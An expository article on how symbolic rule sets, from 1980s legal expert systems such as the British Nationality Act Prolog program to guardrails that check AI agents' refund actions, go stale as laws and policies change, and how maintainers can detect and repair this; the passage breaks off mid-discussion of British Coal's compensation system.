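# Keeping symbolic safety constraints correct as the rules they encode change: legal expert systems and guardrails for AI agents

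## What symbolic constraints are and how they go out of date

A symbolic constraint is a rule in formal logic or program code that a computer applies the same way every time to permit or block an action. Payroll programs have applied tax rules this way for decades. Companies now apply similar rules to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example by issuing refunds or changing customer records. Engineers call such a check a guardrail. It runs outside the model, inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or actions, and can block them.

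The rules in a guardrail usually encode a document written in ordinary language, such as a law, a company policy or a safety standard. That document is the source text, and its machine-executable version is the rule set, called a knowledge base or rule base in older writing. When somebody amends the source text, the computer keeps enforcing the old rule until somebody updates the rule set too.

Such rules are attractive because they can exclude an action altogether. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent broke its requirements on a customer-service benchmark. The share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 20% with the later GPT-5. Newer models presumably do better still, but a better model only makes violations rarer, and a company that fears even one irreversible transaction wants the action ruled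 out.

### From a sentence to a decision

Suppose a shop has a refund policy with two clauses:

> 1. An agent may refund a purchase if the customer made it within the last 30 days and is the account holder.
> 2. The account holder is the person who opened the account.

Formalization is the work of translating this text into a rule set, by hand or with a language model. One result, with P for the purchase and C for the customer, is:

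```
allow_refund(P, C)    if  within_window(P) and account_holder(C, P)
within_window(P)      if  today - purchase_date(P) <= 30
account_holder(C, P)  if  user_id(C) = opener_id(account(P))
```

The yes-or-no conditions, `within_window` and `account_holder`, are predicates. The first two lines come from clause 1 and the last line from clause 2. Researchers call this correspondence between the rules and their source isomorphism. Strictly, it means one rule for each piece of the source. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) relaxes this by allowing a clause to become several rules, as long as no rule combines several clauses.

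A customer writes that the boots she bought three weeks ago leak and asks for a refund, so the agent calls the refund tool. Before the tool runs, the guardrail has to determine whether each predicate is true of this order, a step known as grounding. It looks up the purchase date, finds that 21 days have passed, and checks that the ID of the logged-in user matches the ID of the person who opened the account. Both conditions hold, so the refund goes through. If the order were 41 days old, the guardrail would block the call and return the reason to the agent, which could then offer something else. Hong and colleagues describe a very similar check for an airline agent, in which a program verifies that `user == ticket.user` before the agent cancels a ticket.

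Grounding is easy here because both facts are stored in database fields. If the request came through a chat window with no login, a language model might have to judge from the conversation whether the writer is the account holder. The logic would still be exact, but its input would be a guess. Some rules are worded so that they always require a judgment. One requirement in the airline benchmark forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking explicitly. The legal literature calls this kind of vagueness open texture, meaning that the wording leaves its application to new cases unsettled. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder substitute, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but a customer who types "I want compensation" would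 fail the test.

### Expert systems, and what a guardrail does differently

Guardrails are related to an older technology, the expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes one that advised physicians on drugs for infections. Its two main parts were a store of if-then rules and an inference engine that chained them together. Given the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", and a question about C, the engine worked backwards to A and asked the user whether A was true. The rules came from specialists, with help from knowledge engineers, who drew out what the experts knew and wrote it in the program's format. *The rise and fall of the legal expert system* (Leith, 2010), a critique, opens with a 1984 passage in which Randall Davis promised that expertise captured in this way would be "essentially immortal". Such permanence is of doubtful value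 for legal rules, which Parliament may repeal.

A legal expert system applies encoded legal rules and expertise to the facts of a case. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) credits a 1986 program for the British Nationality Act with showing that legislation could run as code.

Neurosymbolic systems use a learned model to interpret language and formal rules to reach a decision. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, uses a typical set-up. A language model turns the description of a case into logical facts, the rules are stored separately, and the logic programming language Prolog derives the conclusion. A neurosymbolic guardrail divides the work in the same way and applies the conclusion to an agent's next action.

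The biggest change since the 1980s is in who decides whether a rule's terms fit the facts. Bench-Capon and Coenen left open-textured terms to the user's judgment, and wanted the program to show the user the relevant guidance and case law. A clerk who had read a recent circular could therefore answer the program's question using a term's new meaning, even if nobody had updated the rules. A guardrail may run without a clerk, taking its facts from a database or a language model, and its decision can take effect before anyone reads it, which removes one informal protection against out-of-date rules.

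### Five ways the refund rule can go wrong

In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) explain that in industries such as drug manufacturing, regulations in natural language have to become "formal, executable constraints", and that a system relying on a written procedure also needs to establish whether it is current or superseded. Legal rules are harder to keep current than rules about subjects such as machine faults. Bench-Capon and Coenen observe that maintainers of fault-diagnosis systems mostly add knowledge, and that the existing knowledge remains true. In law, legislators repeal and amend rules as well as add them, and a court can overturn a settled interpretation.

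The mildest change is a new number. If the shop cuts its refund window to 14 days, the constant 30 in the second line becomes wrong. One edit fixes it if the number occurs in only one place, but experts' shortcuts tend to scatter or bury such numbers. Bench-Capon and Coenen give the example of a British pension for people who were over pensionable age, then 65 for men and 60 for women, on 5 July 1948. A clerk in the early 1990s could apply this as "men aged 108 and women aged over 103". That picks out the right people, but the rule has to be edited every 5 July even though the law has not changed.

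Even when only a number in a rule changes, the date of the change matters. If the refund window drops from 30 days to 14 on 1 June, the policy has to say whether a purchase made on 25 May keeps its 30 days, and the rule set may have to hold both versions. A rule's valid time is the period for which it governs events. Its record time is the period during which people held that version to be the law. The two differ when people learn of a change late. If the guardrail's maintainers hear of the June change only on the 20th, the refunds of the preceding weeks will have followed the recorded rules but broken the ones in force.

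Redefining a term can change the effect of rules whose own wording stays the same. Suppose the shop rewrites clause 2 so that "account holder" includes anyone the opener has authorised. Clause 1 is unchanged, but refund decisions change, and so does every other decision that depends on the same predicate. The third line, which defines the predicate, is now out of date. Because the definition is kept separate, one edit there updates every rule that uses it. A programmer who had compared user IDs directly inside each rule would have to find every comparison. The pension law is structured the same way, with pensionable age defined in section 27 and the entitlement set out in section 39. If Parliament equalised the ages in section 27, a maintainer looking at "men aged 108" would have no sign that the amendment affected it.

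Suppose instead that the shop adds an exception: no refunds on clearance items. The allowing rule now lacks a condition, the vocabulary lacks a predicate, and someone has to find out where the order database records clearance sales. The tempting repair is to leave the old rule alone and put a new one beside it:

```
within_window(P) and account_holder(C, P)  ->  allow
clearance(P)                               ->  not allow
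```

These two lines are logically consistent only if no account holder ever asks for a refund on a clearance item inside the window, because such a request would be both allowed and not allowed. Bench-Capon and Coenen call this a soft inconsistency, meaning that the rule set excludes something everyone knows happens. How a real program handles such a request depends on how it is built, and one that stops at the first permitting rule will pay the refund. A sound edit adds "and not clearance(P)" to the original rule or gives the exception explicit priority.

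A new official interpretation is harder to spot because the text of the rule doesn't change. Suppose the shop's legal department decides that a customer "makes" a purchase of pre-ordered goods on the day the shop dispatches them. The second line still counts from the order date for all goods, so the guardrail now wrongly refuses people who waited three months for delivery. A landmark judgment has the same effect in law. Leith argues that interpretation shifts all the time with the context in which lawyers use a text, so any formal version is "static and conservative". If that is right, the fourth edition of a rule set is as likely to be out of date as the first. The argument is weaker for a shop, which can announce what its own policy means.

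Finally, a tool or data field can change while the rule's text and interpretation stay the same. Suppose the shop moves to a new order system in which `purchase_date` holds the date of the latest change to an order. A customer who bought boots in January and corrected the delivery address in April now appears to have bought them in April. Every line of the rule set still matches the policy, but the grounding is wrong. If the field had disappeared, the program would probably have stopped with an error and somebody would have investigated. A field that keeps its name but changes its meaning causes no such error. Paper forms can change in a similar way. In the pension example, if the claim form starts recording date of birth instead of age, the convenient rule becomes "men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888", although the Act has not changed.

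### Stale or mistranslated, verified or validated

A stale rule was correct when it was written and became wrong when its source changed, unlike a mistranslated rule, which was wrong from the start. For example, if a programmer types `< 30` instead of `<= 30`, a customer who asks on day 30 is refused a refund that the policy allows. Anyone who carefully compares the code with the policy can find that mistake, but they will find a stale rule only if they have the current policy. An edit can also update a stale rule and mistranslate the new one, as when the refund window changes to 14 days and a hurried maintainer writes `< 14` instead of `<= 14`.

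Verification means checking a rule set for internal faults, such as contradictions and rules that can never apply. Validation means checking that it gives the answers its source text requires. The day after the shop moves to 14 days, the 30-day rule set will still pass verification, because its rules don't conflict with one another. Only validation can expose a stale rule. Bench-Capon and Coenen call for two forms of validation: an expert reads the rules against the sources, and the maintainers run test cases, each designed to exercise a known part of the rule set so that a failure shows which part to check.

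Programmers store such cases with their expected answers and rerun them as regression tests after every edit. The expected answers can also go out of date. If the stored answer for an account holder at 20 days is "allow", the test passes under the outdated refund rule and fails under the corrected one, so whoever edits the rule has to review the tests too. Semantic comparison partly avoids this problem by computing which cases two versions of a rule decide differently. When the refund window is cut from 30 days to 14, the comparison lists account holders' purchases made 15 to 30 days ago. A manager who cannot read code can look at that list and judge whether the shop meant to refuse those refunds.

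### Three difficulties from the expert-system years

Accounts of why legal expert systems stalled usually mention brittleness, maintenance and dependence on expert curation. A brittle system fails on cases that its builders did not foresee. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, a plan to supply computers with common sense, quote John McCarthy's complaint that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". The refund rule, for example, fails on gifts. The guardrail refuses a man who received the boots for his birthday because he is not the account holder. A shop assistant would see that the policy's author had forgotten about gifts and would ask a manager.

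Maintenance is the work of keeping the rule set correct as its source changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen thought it the greatest barrier to practical use, ahead of the difficulty of building the systems. They argued that an organisation will pay for a rule set only if it expects the rule set to last. A fault-diagnosis program lasts about as long as the machine it diagnoses, but nobody can predict how long a legal program will last without some assurance that its owners can keep it current. Payroll software must also be updated when the law changes, but governments announce new rates and thresholds well ahead, and programmers know where to put them. Expertise and precedent change at irregular intervals and in unpredictable places.

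People who understand both the subject and the formalism must write the rules and make every later edit. Lenat and colleagues called the supply of this labour the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) still names that bottleneck, along with brittleness, as the reason symbolic legal systems failed to scale. Language models can now draft formal rules, which should reduce the work of the first translation, but it is less clear that they remove the need for experts. *Reasoners or Translators?* reports that full formal translation of tax law remains challenging, and Hong and colleagues object that rules written by a model lose the guarantee that made them attractive. Brittleness also makes the bottleneck worse, because the usual remedy is to add more rules, which the same few experts must then maintain.

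### Four questions to ask of any rule set

To find out what happened to a rule set when its source changed, one can ask what changed, who noticed, who edited the rules, and how they checked the edit.

Depending on what changed, the fault may lie in a constant, a definition, a missing condition, an interpretation or a data field. An official may be responsible for noticing changes, a program may detect them by comparing versions of a text, or a customer may discover one through a wrongful refusal. A text comparison will miss both the legal department's ruling on pre-orders and the altered `purchase_date`. The policy's owner, a knowledge engineer, an outside supplier or a language model might edit the rules, and the person who best understands the policy often cannot read the code. Checking that the new rule set contains no contradictions verifies it, but does not show that a customer on day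 20 gets the answer the policy now requires.

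## The British Nationality Act program and the amendments since

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an experiment by the logic programming group at Imperial College London to find out whether Prolog suited legislation. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the *British Nationality Act 1981* into logic without expert legal help. The full translation came to about 500 rules. The group chose this Act because it was largely self-contained and, in 1983, too new to have any case law. It was also controversial, and they hoped that formal definitions would help clarify the controversy.

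The group did not intend to build a working system. They tried the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, got a portion of about 150 rules running on a small microcomputer, and moved on to other laws. Nobody maintained the rules as Parliament amended the Act, so there is no history of updates to study. But the published rules survive, and legislation.gov.uk, the British government's website of statutes, lists the amendments. Applying the amendments to the rules after the fact is still a fair test of the group's claim that close resemblance to the Act's text "makes the implementation easier to maintain as the legislation changes". Later researchers developed that resemblance into an engineering method called isomorphism.

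### The Act as Horn clauses

A definite Horn clause is a rule with exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, written "A if B1 and B2 and ... and Bn". A clause with no conditions is a fact, such as "Peter was born in the UK". Where the law offers two routes to the same result, the programmer writes two clauses. A clause can conclude neither "A or B" nor "not A". These limits allow Prolog to run the clauses as a program. Like MYCIN's inference engine, Prolog works backwards from a conclusion to its conditions. It can settle these from other clauses, from stored facts or, with the add-on that the group used, by asking the user.

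Section 1(1) of the Act makes a child born in the UK a British citizen if either parent is, at that moment, a British citizen or settled there. "Settled" roughly means living in the country with no time limit on one's stay. The rule covers births from 1 January 1983, the date of the Act's commencement. In a more compact notation than the authors used, with X for the child, Z for a parent and D for a date, it becomes:

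```
citizen(X)                   if  born_in_uk(X) and born_on(X, D)
                                 and D >= commencement
                                 and has_qualifying_parent(X, D)
has_qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Z, X) and citizen_on(Z, D)
has_qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Z, X) and settled_in_uk(Z, D)
parent(Z, X)                 if  mother(Z, X)
parent(Z, X)                 if  father(Z, X)
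```

The first clause follows the subsection almost phrase by phrase, and the next two encode its paragraphs (a) and (b). The last two express common knowledge that the Act's drafters did not need to write down.

The paper includes a sample run about a boy called Peter. To decide whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, the program prompted the user for his date and place of birth (3 May 1983, in the UK) and his father's name. It then had to establish that his father, William, was a citizen on the day Peter was born. That depended on section 11, which gave British citizenship to people who had held citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with the right of abode, just before the Act took effect. William met both conditions, so Peter was a citizen. The user could type "why" to see the rule behind a question and "how" to see the steps of the proof. For simplicity, the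 example omitted the rules on illegitimate children, so the program never checked whether William was married to Peter's mother, which could decide a case in 1983.

Some of the Act's terms are vague, among them "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that a vague condition was met and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Its developers considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but decided against them. This also made the program easier to maintain, because a rule of thumb about good character goes out of date when courts or officials change their view, whereas a condition left to the user needs no edit. However, users may judge the condition wrongly. In its assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, the computational law research project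 COHUBICOL (2022) objects that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms, so an answer that rests on a user's reading may not match theirs.

Negative conditions caused more trouble. Prolog treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails, which is called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions, because the general rule stands unless somebody can show that an exception applies. Applied naively to abandoned babies, though, it produced the opposite of what the law says. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless somebody shows otherwise. When nobody knew who the parents were, the program could not prove that either of them qualified, so it concluded that neither did and refused the baby citizenship. The fix was a separate predicate for a parent who does not qualify. The presumption then failed only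 if the user could identify both parents and neither was a citizen or settled. The rule set now contained both a positive and a negative test of a parent's status, and a maintainer would have to keep the two consistent.

### Who is a parent, and when

The rules above are a first draft, and later provisions of the Act required changes to them. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register as citizens if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). The program therefore had to record when a child became a citizen and under which subsection, so the conclusion of the first clause changed from `citizen(X)` to something like `acquires(X, D, "1.1")`. Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, was easier because it only required some extra clauses.

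Then they reached the definitions. Under section 50(9) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* as Parliament first passed it, a woman was the mother of every child she bore, but a man was the father only of his legitimate children. This required a small change to the clauses for "parent". Section 47 required much larger changes. It treated a child born outside marriage whose parents later married as legitimate from the wedding day, provided that the law of the father's domicile gave the marriage that effect. For example, a girl born in March whose parents marry in September has no father under the Act in June but has one in October. "Z is a parent of X" is therefore incomplete without a date, so they replaced it with "Z is a parent of X on date D" and had to modify every rule that had "parent" among its conditions.

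Search-and-replace would not have been enough, because somebody has to work out which date the law requires for each use of the word. The girl's claim under section 1(1) depends on whether her father was a citizen when she was born in March, but he counts as her father only from September, so the rule has to treat the two dates separately. A rule about registration might need a third date.

Part of the difficulty, according to Kowalski's 1989 paper on the same program, *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, is that in a long and complex text, the places where a predicate is a condition are harder to find than the places where it is the conclusion. A maintainer who changes what makes somebody a father can go to the clauses that conclude "father", but adding a date to "parent" means going to every rule that relies on it. Sergot and colleagues found that,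 once they had hundreds of rules, the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck" and usually depended on whether they had chosen a convenient predicate at the start. They planned to build data dictionaries and special editors to help. A modern code editor lists every use of a predicate at once, but the maintainer still has to choose the dates.

The Act did not change during this work. Section 47 is two sentences long, and a lawyer who has read it keeps it in mind when the word "father" comes up elsewhere. The program could not represent the new information until someone added a date to each rule. Modeling the rules closely on the Act's text did not prevent this, because the rules for other sections had to change even though their text had not.

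### New territories and soldiers' children

The first of the later amendments, the *British Overseas Territories Act 2002*, widened the places where a birth confers citizenship by inserting two phrases into section 1(1). A child could now be born in the UK or "in a qualifying territory on or after the appointed day", and the parent could be settled in the UK "or that territory". The *British Overseas Territories Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* explain that a qualifying territory is any British overseas territory except the Sovereign Base Areas, which are military bases in Cyprus, and that the appointed day is the day these changes took effect. To find the date, a maintainer needs another document, *The British Overseas Territories Act 2002 (Commencement) Order 2002*, which set it at 21 May 2002.

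The change to section 1(1) is fairly local in the rule set. A new clause covers births in the territories. The parent test also needs a new clause, because "that territory" ties the parent's home to the child's birthplace. A baby born in Bermuda can qualify through a parent settled in Bermuda, but not through one settled in Gibraltar. Since `has_qualifying_parent` already takes the child as an argument, its new clause can look up where the child was born, and the rules that call `has_qualifying_parent` don't need to change.

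The negative test for abandoned babies needs editing as well. Suppose somebody finds a newborn in Gibraltar in 2003, and the police identify both parents, of whom only the mother was settled in Gibraltar and neither was a British citizen. The unedited test checks only for citizenship and settlement in the UK, so both parents fail it and the baby loses the presumption. Parliament inserted "or that territory" into section 1(2) too, and because the program follows the text closely, that change would lead a careful maintainer to the problem, even though the predicate that needs the edit exists only in the program.

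The same Act replaced "dependent territory" with "British overseas territory" throughout. This renaming changes no answers if the maintainer catches every occurrence, which software does reliably. A riskier amendment added "and the qualifying territories" after "outside the United Kingdom" in section 2, which covers citizenship by descent. A woman born in Bermuda in 1990 to a London-born British mother had been a British citizen by descent, because Bermuda is outside the UK. Under the new wording she no longer fits section 2, because Bermuda is a qualifying territory. She doesn't fit section 1(1) either, because she was born before the appointed day. A program containing only the new wording would no longer classify her as a British citizen unless she qualified by another route.

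The law does not do this, because Schedule 1 of the 2002 Act provides that the change to section 2 does not affect people born before it took effect. That provision is in the amending Act but not in the words inserted into section 2, so a programmer who copies the new section 2 accurately still gets a wrong answer for the woman from Bermuda. Section 1(1) avoids this problem because its drafters put the date in the rule itself, so a programmer who copies the rule also copies the date.

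The armed forces amendment suits the program best. Subsection (1A), which the Borders, Citizenship and Immigration Act 2009 inserted into the *British Nationality Act 1981*, makes a child born in the UK or a qualifying territory a citizen if either parent is a member of the armed forces at the time of the birth. It becomes one new clause, with the conclusion `acquires(X, D, "1.1A")`. The clauses for subsection (1) need no change, but those for subsections (3) and (4) do. Both subsections gave registration rights to children who were not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)", and Parliament added (1A) to each list. If a maintainer forgot to do the same, the program would wrongly conclude that a soldier's child who was already a citizen was entitled to register as one. The two insertions would be hard to miss in the amended text, and a later amendment added section 10A to the same two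 lists.

The maintainer still has to look outside the new subsection for some facts. It applies from "the relevant day", which subsection (9) defines as the day appointed for the commencement of section 42 of the 2009 Act, without giving a calendar date. Section 50 defines membership of the armed forces by reference to the Armed Forces Act 2006 and excludes some people by reference to a 1933 Act on visiting forces. The original program left the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971 to a human expert or to a separate formalization of that Act, and it could have handled these references the same way.

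### Two children and one definition

Two hypothetical children, Alice and Ben, were born in the UK in 2004 and 2007. Each has a British father domiciled in England and a mother who is neither British nor settled, and neither couple has ever married. Under section 1(1), each child's citizenship depends entirely on whether the father counts as a parent.

When Alice was born in 2004, the original section 50(9) was still in force. Because she was not legitimate, she had no father in nationality law and did not become a citizen at birth. If her parents had married in 2010, section 47 would have treated her as legitimate from the date of the marriage.

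A different definition applies to Ben. The *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* replaced section 50(9) and removed the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children. Under the new section 50(9A), a child's father was the mother's husband at the time of the birth. If she had no husband, the father was the man treated as such under the law on fertility treatment or, failing that, a person who could prove paternity in a prescribed way. Under regulations from the Home Office (2006), he could do so by being named on a birth certificate issued within a year of the birth or by satisfying the Secretary of State with other evidence, such as a DNA test. Ben's father is named on such a certificate, so Ben has been a citizen since birth.

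In the text of the Act, the new definition of "father" replaced the old one. A maintainer who wanted the rule set to resemble the Act would likewise replace the old clauses for "father" with new ones. The program would then give the right answer for Ben but wrongly declare Alice a citizen. Section 50(9A) does not give the relevant date. Parliament passed the change in 2002, but *The Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002 (Commencement No. 11) Order 2006* brought it fully into force only on 1 July 2006, and the change applies only to children born on or after that day. On legislation.gov.uk, a footnote to section 50 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* gives the date and cites section 162(5) of the amending Act for the limit to later births.

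| Definition of "father" in the rule set | Alice, born 2004 | Ben, born 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition only | Not a citizen (right) | Not a citizen (wrong) |
| New definition only | Citizen (wrong) | Citizen (right) |
| Both, chosen by date of birth | Not a citizen (right) | Citizen (right) |

A correct rule set keeps both definitions and chooses between them by the child's date of birth. With F for the father and T for the date on which he has to count as one:

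```
father(F, X, T)  if  born_on(X, D) and D <  1 July 2006
                     and father_under_old_rule(F, X, T)
father(F, X, T)  if  born_on(X, D) and D >= 1 July 2006
                     and father_under_new_rule(F, X)
```

The same definition applies to Alice no matter when somebody asks about her. A program that loaded only the current law each morning would have been right about her in 2005 but would be wrong in 2026. The old definition no longer applies to new births, but it still applies to people born while it was in force, and Alice may need it for a passport application at sixty.

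The *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* repealed section 47, but the Act's explanatory notes describe the section as redundant only for children born after the change. It too therefore has to stay in the rule set, along with the extra date that it made necessary for every use of "parent". Parliament also had to change more than one definition, removing mentions of legitimacy from sections 3 and 17 and from two paragraphs of Schedule 2.

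Home Office caseworkers already work with both the old and new rules. Their guidance, *Nationality policy* (2019), sets these out one after the other under headings by date of birth, and it still applies section 47 to births before July 2006. The guidance also shows how easily a rule can be mistranslated into code. The heading and the detailed rule cover children born "on or after 1 July 2006", but the summary above them refers to children "born after 1 July 2006". A programmer who worked from the summary would write `>` instead of `>=` and apply the wrong definition to every child born on 1 July 2006.

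Under the same guidance, a birth certificate issued within 12 months is simple proof only if the birth was registered before 10 September 2015, so that part of the rule depends on the date of registration, while the definition of father depends on the date of birth. Alice can also now apply to become a citizen, because the Immigration Act 2014 created new registration routes for people born before July 2006, as Today's Family Lawyer explains in *citizenship for children of unmarried parents*. Registration would not make her a citizen from birth, and a program that treated it as if it did would repeat the overwriting error in a subtler form.

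The program's questions to users would also need attention. In Peter's case it asked who his father was and accepted the answer without checking it. Since April 2009 the Act's definition of "father" has included some women, namely second female parents under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. The clause that makes a father a parent still works without an edit, because the drafters kept the word and widened its meaning. But a user who relies on the everyday meaning of "father" will answer wrongly in these cases. The Home Office guidance also treats the mother's husband as the father even when he has been shown not to be the biological father. A claimant in a 2018 High Court judgment published by the National Archives disputed that reading. Her mother's husband was not British but her biological father was, and she argued that she could take her nationality from her biological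 father. The Act had been chosen for the program partly because no such cases existed yet.

Peter's case would have been useless as a regression test here, because he qualifies under both the old definition and the new one, since nobody asked whether his parents were married. To catch the mistake about Alice, the test set needs a child born before July 2006 to an unmarried father, with "not a citizen" as the expected answer. But a maintainer who had misunderstood the commencement rule might wrongly change that expected answer along with the code. Semantic comparison would be a better safeguard. It would list every child born to an unmarried British father between 1983 and 2006 as a case whose outcome had changed, and a nationality lawyer would see at once that something was wrong.

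### Changes outside the Act's text

A rule set that mirrors one Act can also miss law that Parliament puts in another. This had happened before Sadri wrote her first rule. The *British Nationality (Falkland Islands) Act 1983*, passed on 28 March 1983, made a child born in the Falklands a British citizen if either parent was a British citizen or settled there (section 1(2)). The program covered only the 1981 Act, so it would have wrongly concluded that a baby born in the Falklands that May was not a British citizen if the parents were settled there but not British citizens themselves.

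Sergot and colleagues had recognised the general danger. Negation as failure treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. They warned that this was unsafe if citizenship might also come from outside the Act, and that finding every legal provision relevant to a case is notoriously hard. COHUBICOL likewise objects that the program treats the Act as independent of other law.

The Falklands law was also retrospective. Section 5 of the *British Nationality (Falkland Islands) Act 1983* treated it as having been in force since 1 January 1983. A baby born in the islands that February to settled parents was not a British citizen by this route under the law as it then stood, but by April the law treated the baby as a citizen from birth. A program that correctly returned "no" in February would have had to return "yes" in April for the baby's status on the same February date. Applying the old rule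 to old births, which gives the right result for Alice, would give the wrong one here.

In 2002 Parliament again conferred citizenship outside the 1981 Act. Section 3 of the *British Overseas Territories Act 2002* made almost everyone who was then a British overseas territories citizen a British citizen as well. A child born in London in 2003 to a mother who became British this way is a citizen under section 1(1)(a). Even with a perfect copy of section 1(1), the program would miss the mother's citizenship and so fail to find a qualifying parent.

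An amendment can change the effect of a section without changing its words. Under section 50(5), nobody counts as ordinarily resident in the UK while breaching the immigration laws. Ordinary residence is part of the test for being settled, so it can determine whether a baby is a citizen. The footnotes to section 50 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* record, under the heading "not altering text", that the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002 modified this subsection from 7 November 2002, partly with retrospective effect. A tool that compared the wording of section 50(5) before and after the change would report no difference. Kowalski had used this subsection as an example of a constraint that is awkward to encode, since one way to enforce it is to add a condition to every rule that relies on ordinary residence. A maintainer who had encoded it that way would have to notice the footnote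 and revisit all of those rules.

The opposite mistake is to encode changes that never take effect. Section 42 of the Borders, Citizenship and Immigration Act 2009 created the armed forces route, but sections 39 to 41, which would have rewritten parts of the naturalisation rules, are not in force. In September 2026 the *British Nationality Act 1981* page on legislation.gov.uk listed twelve changes that its editors had yet to apply. Eleven come from those three sections, and the editors mark them all for repeal under a 2022 Act, although that repeal is not in force either. A maintainer who encoded the whole 2009 Act when Parliament passed it would have been enforcing requirements that have never been in force.

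## British Coal's compensation rules and the first maintenance tools

No office relied on the nationality program, so nobody received a wrong decision when it fell behind the law. The next system was intended for staff at British Coal, the state-owned company that ran most of Britain's coal mines. They processed compensation claims from employees injured at work. They were not lawyers, and they worked from the legislation, reports of important judgments and a detailed manual. Around 1990 the University of Liverpool, the computer manufacturer ICL and British Coal began a two-year project called MAKE (Maintenance Assistance for Knowledge Engineers). The project partners built an expert system for the claims staff, but mainly as a test bed for tools to help maintainers keep such systems up to date.

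### Expected life and the decision to invest

Bench-Capon and Coenen, the Liverpool researchers who described the project, concluded that maintenance was the greatest barrier to routine use of legal expert systems. They had started from a question that people often put to their field, which was why so few organisations used these systems if the prototypes worked. There was demand for them. Paul Duffin, of the British government's computing agency, had written in 1988 that such systems might be "the single most significant development to emerge since the computer itself" for government administration. The nationality program and others had shown that they could be built. Fitting a system to the work of a particular office took extra time, but Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that this only made construction more expensive.

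Their argument is about investment, and a simple inequality captures it, although they did not write one. Let B be the cost of building the system, s the yearly saving from using it, m the yearly cost of keeping its rules correct, and L the number of years it stays in use. The system pays for itself if:

```
(s - m) * L  >  B
```

For a program that diagnoses faults in a machine, m is small and L is roughly the life of the machine. A manager can't estimate either value for a legal system without knowing how the maintainers will cope with amendments. Bench-Capon and Coenen thought it "the purest folly" to spend B without those estimates.

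The inequality also implies that the argument is weak when a system saves enough in its first year to cover its development cost, because the manager then hardly needs to know L. *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon, 1989) describes one such system in Britain, the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice system, which helped social security clerks tell people what pension to expect. It handled more than 300,000 cases a year and recovered its development cost in less than a year. Its rules drew on the legislation without following the structure of the text, and the developers left out everyone who had worked abroad, whose cases were harder and easy to identify. They chose expert-system software partly because they expected it to be easier to maintain, but uncertainty about future amendments did not stop the department from investing. The thesis fits best where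 the savings are modest and take years to add up. Bench-Capon and Coenen presented it as a belief, supported by reasoning and by figures from one employer. They had not surveyed organisations that had decided against buying a system.

Expert systems outside law were also expensive to maintain. The best-known commercial success of the period was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its computers. Bench-Capon and Coenen cited the "ever growing team maintaining XCON" as evidence of the problems with adding rules one by one, which is how XCON's admirers often described the upkeep of expert systems. A later review, *Case-Based Reasoning*, also lists difficult maintenance among the general problems of knowledge-based systems. In terms of the inequality, XCON had a high and rising m, but s was presumably higher still, since Digital kept enlarging the maintenance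 team. Bench-Capon and Coenen expected maintenance to be harder in law, because amendments also make existing rules wrong.

### A year of changes at British Coal

Bench-Capon and Coenen listed the changes that the claims staff had to deal with in a typical year, to show how fast a legal rule set would go out of date. Statutory instruments, in the third row, are regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act.

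| Kind of change | Fewest a year | Most a year |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments in British Coal cases | 10 | 20 |
| Relevant judgments about other employers | 5 | 5 |
| New statutory instruments | 0 | 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 | 10 |
| Company policy decisions | 10 | 15 |
| Shifts in expertise | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **65** | **100** |

The minimum counts zero statutory instruments because the only figure given for them is "up to 20", so the true minimum was probably higher. The total is between one and two changes a week.

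The last row, British Coal's own estimate, covers several kinds of change. Doctors might come to accept that a particular substance causes dermatitis. A firm of solicitors might start issuing writs whenever British Coal failed to settle a claim within a certain time, which would change the risk of letting a claim wait. Opinions about a method of work might also change.

These figures are for changes in what the staff needed to know, not edits to a rule set. Many of the changes were minor, and a judgment that confirmed existing practice might require no edit, while a single statutory instrument could require a dozen. Even so, the changes were too frequent for a single annual update, which Bench-Capon and Coenen called unacceptable. If the changes arrived evenly, the average change would wait six months, and on the day before the update the rules would be 65 to 100 changes behind.

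The source of a change also affects who is likely to notice it. New legislation accounts for at most 20 of the 100. A maintainer who followed only legislation would miss at least 65 changes a year, including every judgment and every company decision. The clerk who opened letters from a firm of solicitors was probably the first to learn that the firm had become more aggressive. Unless that clerk told the knowledge engineer, the system would keep giving advice based on the firm's old habits.

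### Why the rules should follow the text

Noticing a change is only useful if the maintainer can find the rules it affects. Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that the usual way of building expert systems made this difficult, because knowledge engineers wrote down experts' working shortcuts. Their pension example, the clerk's rule that admits "men aged 108", has a number in it that combines three facts:

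```
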